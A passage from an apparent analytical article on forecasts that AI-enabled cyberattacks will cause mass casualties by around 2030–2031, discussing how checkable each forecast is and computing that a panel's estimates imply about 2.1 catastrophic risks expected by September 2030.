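| Saeri and colleagues' panel (21%) | September 2030 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm |
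| Hayden | Perhaps 2031 | An attack on a scale not seen before |
| Robert Lee | None | Deaths from an attack on industrial equipment |

All of these forecasts could come true without a mass-casualty event. Amodei's is about what a swarm could do, so it would not prove him wrong if nothing happened by the deadline. The NCSC's forecast is the easiest to check, but investigators will have to establish that the malware used AI, which they have often been unable to do.

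A single 21% forecast is almost impossible to check, because an event with that probability usually doesn't happen. The panel's forecasts are easier to check together. If the world carries on as usual, the panel gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe to 18 of the 24 risks and at least 5% to the other six. The expected number of risks that turn catastrophic by September 2030 is therefore at least:

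18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1

If none has done so by then, the panel was probably too pessimistic. The test is not conclusive, because one disaster could count under several risks, so the average could be above two even if the most likely number was zero.

A useful casualty forecast would give the probability that a digital act will cause a mass-casualty event by a certain date. It would also have to specify whether it includes excess deaths, because official counts can miss most of the deaths in a blackout.
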